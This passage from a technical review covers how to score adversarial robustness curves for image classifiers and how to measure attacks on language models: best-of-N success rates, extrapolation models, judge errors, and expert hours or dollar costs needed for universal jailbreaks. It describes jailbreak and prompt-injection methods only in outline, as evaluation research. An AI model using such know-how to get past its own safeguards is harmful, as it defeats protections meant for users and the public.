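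The noise curve also helps check whether the attack was strong enough, because measuring it needs no gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that had only masked their gradients, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that raises the adversarial curve but leaves the noise curve unchanged is therefore worth testing with a stronger attack. This check isn't conclusive, though. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model is robust to small ℓ∞ changes but scored 78% in Gaussian noise, compared with 97% for an ordinary model, probably because it rounds pixels towards black or white.

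A stricter check uses a theorem that holds for any classifier, however curved its boundary. If a model gets 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of those copies lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.23 of a failure. An evaluator can test an attack against this bound by starting it from the noisy copies instead of the original image. If the attack typically needs a perturbation of 0.5, it has missed closer failures that the theorem guarantees exist.

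## Reducing the curve to one score

Ranking models on a leaderboard requires reducing each model's robustness curve to one score. Robust accuracy at a customary budget uses only one point on the curve. Most proposed replacements use a range of budgets, but they weight those budgets differently and can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Area, mean and median

The most common replacement is the area under the curve from zero to a cutoff budget c. For a single image with minimum distance d, the curve is 1 below d and 0 from d onward. The area under it up to c is a rectangle of height 1 and width d, or width c if d is larger than c. The curve for the whole test set is the average of these single-image curves, so

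area up to c = average over the test images of min(d, c).

If c is larger than every minimum distance, the area is the mean minimum distance. Dividing the area by c gives the average robust accuracy over budgets from 0 to c.

Classifier A from the earlier example has minimum distances of 1, 1, 6, 6 and 6, and classifier B has a distance of 3 on all five inputs.

| Score | Classifier A | Classifier B |
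|---|---|---|
| Area up to 3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Area up to 4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Area up to 5 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Area with no cutoff (mean distance) | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Median distance | 6 | 3 |

B scores higher with any cutoff below about 4.3, and A scores higher with any cutoff above it. Choosing a cutoff is therefore another way of choosing a budget. Area penalizes near misses less than accuracy at a fixed budget does, because an image that breaks just below the cutoff gets almost full credit, but distance beyond the cutoff still adds nothing to the score.

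Removing the cutoff lets a few highly robust images dominate the mean. If one of A's inputs had a distance of 26 instead of 6, A's mean would double to 8. The median avoids this because it is the budget at which the curve falls to 50%, but it does not reflect how fragile the weakest images are. A's median would still be 6 if the model misclassified its two fragile inputs without any attack.

*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) argues for a wide range of perturbation sizes, because attackers may use many sizes and people can often still recognise the class after a visible change. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses area to compare attacks whose curves cross, and suggests fitting the range to the situation. For example, an attacker needs small changes if security staff supervise an intrusion detector, but can make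 larger ones if it is unattended.

The range can also start above zero. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026) averages accuracy over ℓ∞ budgets from 0.05 to 0.35 for a classifier that sees each training example only once. An image misclassified under a perturbation smaller than 0.05 adds nothing to the average, however close to 0.05 the perturbation was. The upper end is more questionable, since one of the datasets is MNIST, where a change of 0.3 can already turn one digit into another.

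### Average certified radius

The same identity applies to certified curves, so the area under one is the average certified radius, a common score for randomised smoothing. The radius counts as zero for each image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong or declines to classify. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily high average certified radius.

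A classifier that always answers "cat" can get a high average radius while ignoring the picture. Noise never changes its answer, so every vote is unanimous. With noise of σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies of each image, every cat photograph gets a radius of about 0.80. A tenth of CIFAR-10 images show cats and the rest count as zero, so the average is 0.08. The radius is proportional to σ, so noise a hundred times stronger raises the average to 8.

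Sun and colleagues also prove that the score is extremely sensitive to improvements on easy images. The radius formula, R = σΦ⁻¹(p), gives a sense of the imbalance at σ = 0.25:

| Change in the share of copies classified correctly | Gain in radius |
|---|---|
| Hard image, from 50% to 60% | 0.06 |
| Easy image, from 99% to 99.9% | 0.19 |

The easy image gains three times as much radius from a much smaller change in accuracy. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, existing training methods that raised the average radius consistently made models less robust on hard images. The researchers then reached a state-of-the-art average on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images, reweighting the data and optimising heavily for the easy ones.

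Comparisons also depend strongly on the number of noisy copies, which limits the radius of the easiest images. Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the distribution of p across images instead of one average. This would show whether a gain came from many hard images or a few easy ones.

### Correcting for clean accuracy

A model with higher clean accuracy starts with a taller curve, which tends to give it a larger area. Cinà and colleagues conclude that area can't fairly compare models with different clean accuracies. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, divide by the starting accuracy to correct for this. For budgets from ε₀ to ε₁, their score is

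R = (area from ε₀ to ε₁) / [ρ(ε₀) × (ε₁ − ε₀)].

A flat curve scores 1 and an immediate collapse scores close to 0.

One study compared the robustness of networks trained on digits (MNIST) and networks trained on photographs (CIFAR-10). It used 20 networks per dataset for each of three architectures, attacked at nine perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3. The same architecture classified about 99% of MNIST images correctly but only about 80% of CIFAR-10 images, so the uncorrected area under the curve would have mixed this difference in accuracy with any difference in robustness. After the correction, the MNIST networks were still more robust.

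For models tested on the same images, the correction can give a higher score to a model that is no more accurate at any budget. When the range starts at zero, R is the average of min(d, c)/c over only the images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. With a cutoff of 6, classifier A scores 4.0/6, or 67%. If a second model matches A except that it misclassifies A's two fragile inputs even without an attack, its distances are 0, 0, 6, 6 and 6. Its area is only 3.6 and its clean accuracy 60%, but its R is 3.6/(0.6 × 6), or 100%.

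The correction therefore suits measuring how fast accuracy declines, while plain area suits a leaderboard based on how many answers remain right. Cairns and colleagues report results for initially correct images in their main text and for all images in an appendix. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict and control simulated environments, also normalises area by clean performance, using task scores instead of classification accuracy.

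Kunhardt and colleagues also warn against using R to compare datasets with different numbers of classes, because a two-class model reduced to guessing keeps 50% accuracy and a ten-class model only 10%. They also warn that the upper limit on perturbation size can be too large. Some of their CIFAR-10 curves rose again at large budgets, which they attribute to saturated images. Their single-step attack must have missed successful perturbations at those budgets, so the extra area under the curve comes from the attack's failures.

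### Counting only usable accuracy

Suppose a mail-sorting system saves money only if it makes errors on at most 5% of letters. Nobody would use it at 60% accuracy, so a model that keeps 60% under attack is no more useful than one that keeps 40%. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, therefore count area only while accuracy stays at or above a threshold τ:

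EVP(τ) = area under the curve from 0 to D(τ),

where D(τ) is the budget at which accuracy first falls below τ. The score doesn't need a cutoff budget, because each model's own curve determines where counting stops.

With τ at 50%, classifier A scores 4.0 and B scores 3.0. With τ at 70%, A scores only 1.0, because its accuracy drops to 60% at a budget of 1, and B still scores 3.0. Real models change places too. McCoppin and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with three adversarially trained ones under ℓ2:

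- With a threshold above about 95%, the ordinary network won.
- Between 85% and 95%, the network trained at a budget of 0.25 won.
- As the threshold fell further, networks trained at successively larger budgets won.

McCoppin and colleagues would base the threshold on the costs and benefits of the application. This is easier for a user to justify than a cutoff in pixel values, but a public leaderboard serves many applications with different costs and benefits. For such cases, they propose a default based on a fixed improvement over guessing, which gives an accuracy threshold of 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for a thousand. The last two are too low to exclude much, since few people would call a ten-class classifier usable at 25% accuracy.

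With a hard threshold, the score can also jump when the threshold changes slightly. Classifier A scores 4.0 at 60% and 1.0 at 61%. McCoppin and colleagues plan to study softer thresholds, which would reduce such jumps.

They compare their score with two earlier ones. The Accuracy-Robustness Area counts only the area above the accuracy of random guessing, whether or not the model is still usable. ROBY divides the range of perturbation sizes over which accuracy exceeds a threshold by the full range of plausible sizes. It requires a maximum size and gives no extra credit for accuracy far above the threshold.

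McCoppin and colleagues add that gains below the threshold are more likely to be illusory, because they tend to occur at sizes where the perturbation may have changed what the image shows. The threshold excludes only some illusory gains. The excessively invariant MNIST model, which has a proven robust accuracy of 87% at 0.4, would earn full credit up to that size with any threshold below 87%.

### Adding confidence

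The scores so far depend only on whether each answer is right. The adversarial hypervolume also depends on how confident the model is. Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024), look for the perturbation of each size that lowers the model's confidence in the correct class the most. They plot the remaining confidence against size and take the area under that curve. With m classes and a probability p for the correct class, the confidence is

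(log m + log p) / log m,

or zero if this is negative. It equals 1 when p is 100% and 0 when p is no higher than guessing. The range of sizes is scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the hypervolume also lies between 0 and 1.

The formula was meant to separate models with similar robust accuracy, including weak defences whose robust accuracy is near zero. But it can score a wrong prediction higher than a right one. With ten classes, a model that gives a wrong class 50% probability and the correct class 45% scores 0.65, while a model that ranks the correct class first with 30% scores 0.48.

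Guo and colleagues also tried a margin version, which uses the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class, and is zero when the model's answer is wrong. The two versions agree on the following pair of CIFAR-10 models, tested with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Hypervolume | Margin version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
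| WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 72.4% | 0.702 | 0.429 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.7% | 60.3% | 0.750 | 0.508 |

The second model is less accurate at both ends of the range but scores better on both versions of the hypervolume. Guo and colleagues suggest that stronger models may concentrate on easy images or be less confident in general, which could be a sign of robustness. If the second explanation is right, the score penalises models for a desirable property.

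Confidence is also easy to change. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large constant before converting them to probabilities pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing any answer. The first model gets at least 72.4% of images right at every budget in the range, so this alone could raise its margin version from 0.429 to at least about 0.72. A leaderboard based on hypervolume would need a rule for how developers scale confidence.

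The published values need checking as well. An undefended network appears in two comparisons with the same clean accuracy and almost the same accuracy under ℓ2 attack, but it scores 0.2127 in one and 0.0009 in the other. The scores of weak defences often differ by less than this.

### Comparing a model with the best in a pool

The Defense Optimality Index of Scionis and colleagues applies the idea behind attack optimality to models. For each image, it takes the largest minimum distance that any model in the pool achieves. These distances describe an imaginary model that combines the best of the pool, called the defence frontier. The index is

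DOI = (area under the model's curve) / (area under the frontier's curve),

with both areas running up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero.

No model can have a distance beyond that budget, so the cutoff never removes anything. By the identity above, the index is the model's mean minimum distance divided by the frontier's mean, so it ranks models in the same order as the mean distance with no cutoff.

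For classifiers A and B, the frontier distances are 3, 3, 6, 6 and 6, with a mean of 4.8. A's index is therefore 4.0/4.8, or 83%, and B's is 62.5%. Adding a third classifier with distances of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 raises the frontier's mean to 6.2, even though that classifier gets four of the five inputs wrong without an attack. A's index drops to 65% and B's to 48% without either classifier changing. Scionis and colleagues fix and publish their reference pool so that new models are measured against the same frontier, but scores from different pools still can't be compared.

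On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the top three models score 87.7%, 83.8% and 83.7% on the index. At the customary budget of 8/255, the top-scoring model ranks third, with 66.7% robust accuracy compared with 67.9% and 67.8% for the other two. Its lead on the index must come from other budgets, but the index doesn't show which ones.

A stronger attack can raise a model's index. When Scionis and colleagues increased an ℓ0 attack from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, the index of one CIFAR-10 model rose from 60.8% to 64.6%. More queries can only lower a model's own curve, so the frontier must have fallen by a larger proportion. The index therefore isn't an upper bound, unlike the curves it summarises.

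Scionis and colleagues present the index as a ranking that requires no reference budget. In practice, the most robust image in the pool sets the range of perturbation sizes, and the definition does not require that image to still show its original class at the largest size. The index thus credits robustness at sizes where the true class may have changed. Two-thirds of the ℓ∞ winner's distances exceed 8/255, a size at which some images already no longer fit their labels, and the index counts the extra distance in full.

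The largest size counted can decide which model ranks higher. If the true class of every input in the example changes at size 4, 1.2 of A's 4.0 points come from sizes where keeping the old answer is a mistake. Counting only sizes up to 4 gives A 2.8 and B 3.0, which puts B ahead. Real images change class at widely varying sizes, so a better version would use a separate cutoff t for each image and average min(d, t). Evaluators would need human labels to set those cutoffs, and could begin with the images with the largest distances.

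### Combining several kinds of perturbation

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested models on 100 ImageNet classes with 32 attacks of five types. The types were ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, elastic attacks, which shift pixels to distort the picture, and JPEG attacks, which alter the numbers that JPEG compression stores. Each type had six or seven sizes, each double the last.

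Kang and colleagues argue for testing a wide range of sizes partly because training models against larger elastic attacks generally improved accuracy against large elastic attacks but lowered it against every other type of attack. A test at a single size can't reveal this effect. The choice of range can also mislead. When they deliberately chose ranges of unequal strength, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results.

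They therefore give a rule for each end of the range. Training at the smallest size should leave accuracy close to that of an ordinary model. The largest size should either greatly reduce accuracy even after adversarial training or confuse people. These rules make the types more comparable, but the second rule allows sizes at which people can no longer recognise the image. A score averaged over the range therefore has the same problem as the Defense Optimality Index.

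A follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), turns this approach into a score. It summarises accuracy over six calibrated sizes for each attack, then averages the results across six attacks, including simulated fog and snow. One network trained on ℓ2 perturbations appeared to resist elastic attacks at small sizes but failed at large ones. According to *Position* (2024), Kaufmann and colleagues later assembled 18 attacks outside the ℓp norms, with their own combined score.

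*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. For every attack, it divided a model's accuracy by that of a small network trained against that attack. The result, as a percentage, is the model's competitiveness ratio, which is 80 if the model keeps 40% accuracy and the small network keeps 50%. This stops attacks that no model can resist from lowering every score, but gives small differences at large perturbation sizes a lot of weight. For example, a model with 6% accuracy scores 50 if the small network has only 12%.

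The best average ratio was 67.76, while the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. Every model's accuracy therefore fell below 4% under at least one attack, which is worse than random guessing among ten classes. The three models with the best worst-case ratios ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average ratio, and they had the lowest clean accuracies of all 16.

Dai and colleagues add a stability constant to detect sudden drops in accuracy. It compares attack types and sizes known during training with others of similar difficulty, and equals the largest ratio of the change in accuracy to the change in difficulty. They measure difficulty by the specialist network's error.

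Scionis and colleagues' 2026 results show how much an average over norms can hide. The table gives the index for five CIFAR-10 models, with each model's rank among 20 in brackets.

| Perturbations used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 72.2% (1) | 17.3% (18) | 19.9% (18) | 13.5% (18) |
| ℓ1 | 63.4% (3) | 81.9% (1) | 73.9% (3) | 43.3% (16) |
| ℓ2 | 50.1% (5) | 64.1% (2) | 82.0% (1) | 54.5% (12) |
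| ℓ∞ | 36.0% (13) | 25.5% (14) | 54.2% (16) | 87.7% (1) |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6% (2) | 60.0% (3) | 60.4% (7) | 45.6% (15) |

A different model leads on each norm, and each leader was trained on that norm. Averaging the four columns would put the ℓ1-trained model first among all 20, while ranking by each model's lowest score would put the ℓ2-trained model first.

Differences in training norm don't fully explain why models change rank between norms. Among the 12 models trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, the one that ranks first under ℓ∞ ranks tenth under ℓ2. Ranks are much more consistent on ImageNet, where all ten models were trained on ℓ∞ perturbations and the same three take the top three places under both norms. A high rank under one norm can carry over to another, but leaderboard designers have to test whether it does.

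Averaging over kinds of perturbation makes sense if users expect a mixture of them, but averaging over attack methods that are permitted the same changes does not. If one method leaves 20% accuracy and another leaves 80%, the average is 50%, but an attacker with access to both would use the first. Adding a useless third method would raise the average further. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) calculates its 0-to-100 score once by averaging over methods and once by using the most effective method for each attack objective. The second score, which can never be higher than the first, is the appropriate one for security.

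### What to publish beside the score

If a leaderboard needs a single score, the area under the curve up to a cutoff that human tests support is the easiest to defend. It includes clean accuracy, it doesn't change when someone adds another model, and a few images that withstand very large perturbations can't raise it without limit. Dividing the area by the cutoff gives the average accuracy over that range of perturbation sizes.

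The most useful data to publish with a score is the list of minimum distances, one per test image, with zero for each image the model misclassifies without an attack. Readers can use it to draw the curve and calculate the area at any cutoff, the median, the corrected area and Expected Viable Performance. With lists for every model in a pool, they can also calculate the Defense Optimality Index. Only the hypervolume needs more data, because it depends on confidence. For a smoothed classifier, the equivalent is the estimated p for each image, with the noise level and the number of noisy copies.

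Each list should state its norm, the attacks and the number of queries, since the distances are only upper bounds. The leaderboard should also show clean accuracy, robust accuracy at the usual budget and human accuracy at the cutoff. If two models swap ranks at another plausible cutoff, it should give the budget where the swap occurs. For scores that combine several perturbation types, it should show the average, the worst result and the result for each type.

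## Attempts and computation as the size of an attack on a language model

All the scores in the previous section rely on a distance between the original input and the changed one, but researchers have not agreed on a distance for text. When they test language models, they usually let the attacker write anything and measure the attacker's effort in attempts, computation or hours of expert work. The attack is usually a jailbreak, which gets a model to answer a request that its safeguards should block, or a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

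### Why text has no agreed perturbation size

A limit on the number of changed words would allow some edits that reverse a text's meaning and forbid others that preserve it. For example, adding "not" to "these tablets are safe with alcohol" reverses the meaning with one word, while a recipe can be almost entirely reworded and still produce the same cake. The usual alternatives have similar problems.

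| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | characters or words inserted, deleted or replaced | whether the meaning has changed |
| Added tokens | words or word pieces that the attacker adds | what the added text does, and any rewording of the rest |
| Embedding distance | distance between the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model | most points in this space match no text, and words with opposite meanings can lie close together |

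Biggio and colleagues could count changed words in spam because the changes they allowed left the sales message intact, but a jailbreak need not preserve the original message. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that norms and edit distance don't capture meaning. They also cite work in which small changes of grammar or tone got past most leading models. Attacks in embedding space can follow gradients as image attacks do, but they are mainly useful to developers because they require access to the model's internals.

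Evaluators also have less need to limit how much an attacker can change a prompt. For images, a size limit keeps the original label valid, but a dangerous answer from a language model is a failure however little the prompt resembles any earlier one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always let attackers use any text for this reason. Evaluators still have to exclude trivial successes, such as a prompt that contains the harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. They also have to compare each answer with the original request, because a reworded prompt may ask for something milder.

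### From one attempt to many

The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of test requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If every request to a model has probability p = 0.01 of succeeding on each independent attempt, ASR@N rises from 1% at one attempt to 63% at 100. If one request in a hundred always succeeds on another model and the rest never do, ASR@N stays at 1% regardless of the number of attempts. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these two models.

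When p varies between requests, ASR@N is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^N. A common way to describe the variation is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). Multiplying this by (1 − p)^N only raises the second exponent by N, so the average has an exact form, the Beta–Binomial formula:

ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β),

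where B is the function that makes the density's total area equal 1. The fraction can also be written as a product:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails on a request that has resisted all earlier attempts. The factors rise towards 1 because the easy requests break early and leave the hard ones. With α = 0.2 and β = 19.8, the average p is 1%, but a request that has survived 100 attempts has a 1 in 600 chance of breaking on the next attempt.

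| Attempts per request | Every request has p = 0.01 | Beta, α = 0.2, β = 19.8 | One in a hundred always breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 30% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 55% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 71% | 1% |

For large N, the share of unbroken requests in the Beta model shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). Under this power law, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−α), which is 0.63 here because α is 0.2. A small α means that many requests are close to unbreakable and the success rate grows slowly.

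For a given success rate at one attempt, the outer columns of the table limit how fast the success rate can rise for any mixture of independent attempts. The column with equal probabilities is the upper limit, and the all-or-nothing column is the lower limit.

Measured success rates fall between these limits. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections against an Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100.

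Two explanations roughly fit these figures. If 63% of the test cases each broke on 7.5% of attempts and the rest never broke, the three rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. If the chance of breaking on each attempt instead varied across test cases according to a Beta distribution, chosen to match the first and last rates, the rate at ten attempts would be 28%, a somewhat worse fit. At 1,000 attempts, the first explanation still predicts 63%, while the second predicts 84%.

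### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Testing every request thousands of times takes a lot of computation. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the Beta model to predict ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per request. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and ran one test for each of the twelve combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two automatic judges. The attacks randomly changed the request's spelling and capitals, added text written by a specially trained model, or had another model rewrite the request.

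They estimated α from the number of successes on each request and then extended the measured curve from n attempts to N:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if attacks succeeded on 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the predicted success rate within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%.

Putting each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N gave an average error of 12.04 percentage points in the twelve tests, compared with 1.66 for the Beta method. The formula barely moves the figure above 60%. Under it, a request with one success in 100 attempts is almost certain to break within 1,000, while a request with no successes never breaks.

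The Beta method's largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. Nine of its twelve predictions were too low and two were too high, so it tends to understate the risk. The formula from Feng and colleagues implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, although they suggest that it grows quickly.

The attack curves can cross, just as robustness curves do. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes were less successful than the added text at one attempt but more successful by 15. At 1,000 attempts, their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the added text.

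The formula can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of requests. In three cases Feng and colleagues predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These predictions used 200 attempts per request, so they are a much easier test than extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found a case that a single Beta distribution doesn't fit. Some requests broke on nearly every attempt, while many others never broke in 100. The researchers added a separate group of requests with a success probability of exactly zero, so the predicted curve levels off below 100%. The size of that group is hard to establish, because a request that didn't break in 100 attempts could still have a success probability as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), in which case it would almost certainly break within 1,000.

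### Whether success follows a fixed power law

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law, using a model based on the physics of particles escaping from traps. Each request has a barrier E, and an attempt succeeds with an average probability of e^(−E). The barriers follow roughly a normal distribution across requests. This makes nearly unbreakable requests much rarer than under a Beta distribution, so each tenfold increase in attempts removes a larger share of the unbroken requests than the last. The exponent therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, N, instead of staying constant.

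Biroli fitted the statistical model to two small open language models using up to 100 altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests, and then ran 10,000 versions of each request. Beyond the fitted range, its predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

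The same work offers an explanation for a pattern that Halder and colleagues had reported, in which the power law gives way to a much faster, exponential fall in the unbroken share. A test set with P requests has an unbroken share of

[(1 − p₁)^N + (1 − p₂)^N + … + (1 − p_P)^N]/P.

Once N is large, the hardest request contributes almost all of this sum, and its term falls exponentially. If the hardest of 400 requests has p = 0.01, the curve begins to bend at around 100 attempts, even if a larger collection would contain harder requests. Biroli tested this by drawing random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the predicted curve until its hardest request dominated the sum, which happened after more attempts in larger subsets. At least in these data, the apparent crossover therefore results from the finite test set.

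The disagreement with Feng and colleagues is smaller than it appears, because they extrapolated tenfold and Biroli extrapolated a hundredfold. On one of Biroli's two language models, the Beta method and the barrier model were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. A rising exponent would also explain why most of Feng and colleagues' predictions were too low. The Beta method seems adequate for extrapolating tenfold, and the barrier model is the better choice beyond that.

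Most of Biroli's evidence comes from adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, though a test with altered characters gave similar results. Both methods assume that attempts are independent, so neither curve predicts how quickly an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed.

### What counts as an attempt

Published rankings of jailbreak attacks often allow some attacks more attempts than others. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. In their initial comparison on one model, an attack that wraps the request in a story had one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had up to 25 responses and succeeded on 64%. When both could use at most five responses, the story attack succeeded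 on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%.

This reversal is due partly to the number of responses and partly to the rewriting attack going from five separate searches to one, which limited the wordings it could test.

Attacks that produce the same number of responses can use very different amounts of computation. One of the eight attacks used 250 rounds of optimisation with up to 512 candidates each, then submitted a single final text. Counted by final responses, this is one attempt, although the search may have evaluated 128,000 candidates. The rewriting attack also calls a model to rewrite each prompt and check for refusals. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting these calls separately and plotting success against effort.

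A fair baseline gives the unaltered request as many attempts as the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests once, without any attack, it gave no successful answers. When they sent each unaltered request 100 times, their strictest judge found at least one successful answer for half of them. Without that baseline, an evaluation would credit an attack that uses 100 attempts with successes that repetition alone can produce.

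Repeating one prompt 100 times also differs from trying 100 versions of it once each. Each version has its own success probability, and repeating a poor one does little to raise the attacker's overall chance of success. Researchers who publish an ASR@N should therefore report how many versions the attacker used and how many responses the model gave to each.

### Errors of the automatic judge

An evaluator can check a misclassified image against its label. It is harder to decide whether a long answer gives real help with a harmful request, and testers usually leave that to another program. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, attacks that translated the request into less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% when scored by a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when scored by a language model following detailed scoring instructions. They ranked first by one method and last by the other.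 Many of the supposed successes were harmless. In 31 of 50 answers checked for one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

A judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly reports success on 1% of harmless answers, and these errors are independent, it will report a false success on 39.5% of requests within 50 attempts and on almost every request within 1,000. Keeping the share of requests with a false success below 1% at 1,000 attempts would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000, which is far too low to verify by checking a few hundred answers.

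Biroli had people check 500 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. They found only 14% of the answers flagged by one judge to be harmful, and 79% of those flagged by the other. The barrier model predicted both judges' curves well, so an accurate extrapolation doesn't show that the successes are real.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) collected ten verdicts on each answer and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with using a single verdict. When they raised the judge's sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes its verdicts more random, one attack's success rate under the ten-verdict rule fell from 86% to 32%.

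Their rule removes lucky successes but also discards real ones. A judge that recognises a harmful answer 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Turning off the judge's randomness makes its verdict repeatable, but only people can check whether the verdict is right.

Judge errors also mean that ASR@N can be wrong in either direction, whereas accuracy under attack on images can only overstate robustness. ASR@N may be too low because the attack is weak, or too high because the judge counts failed attempts as successes. Rando and colleagues also point out that a defence that blocks every answer its internal judge flags will get a perfect score if the evaluator uses the same judge.

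### Expert hours and dollars

Attack success rates barely distinguish one model from another when nearly every attack works. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested four models in 2024, which gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attacks five times.

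The institute now also reports how long its experts need to break a model's safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team (the group that simulates attacks), describes models whose safeguards took 10 minutes to break and others, six months later, that took 7 hours. These times are for universal jailbreaks, which Davies defines as reusable methods for getting accurate harmful information across many interactions, so a single offensive reply doesn't count. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, though the team found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

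The time an attack takes depends on the subject as well as the model. Davies reports 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The article also describes the team using software to send thousands of automated prompts to another system, so an hour of expert time can include a lot of computation.

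Expert time is a realistic measure of attack size, but it is noisy. If a team has the same chance of success in every hour, the times needed to break two equally robust models would differ by a factor of at least 2 in about two-thirds of comparisons, and by a factor of at least 40 in only about one in twenty. The 40-fold improvement is therefore probably real, but a difference between five hours and seven means little. A team that has broken many models should also be faster on the next one, which would make improvements in safeguards look smaller than they are.

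The price of an attack is an easier measure to reproduce. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. To count as universal, a jailbreak must work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
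|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, estimated above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, estimated above $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a lower limit only for this toolkit. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, so a skilled person might break the two strongest models for less.

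### What developers publish

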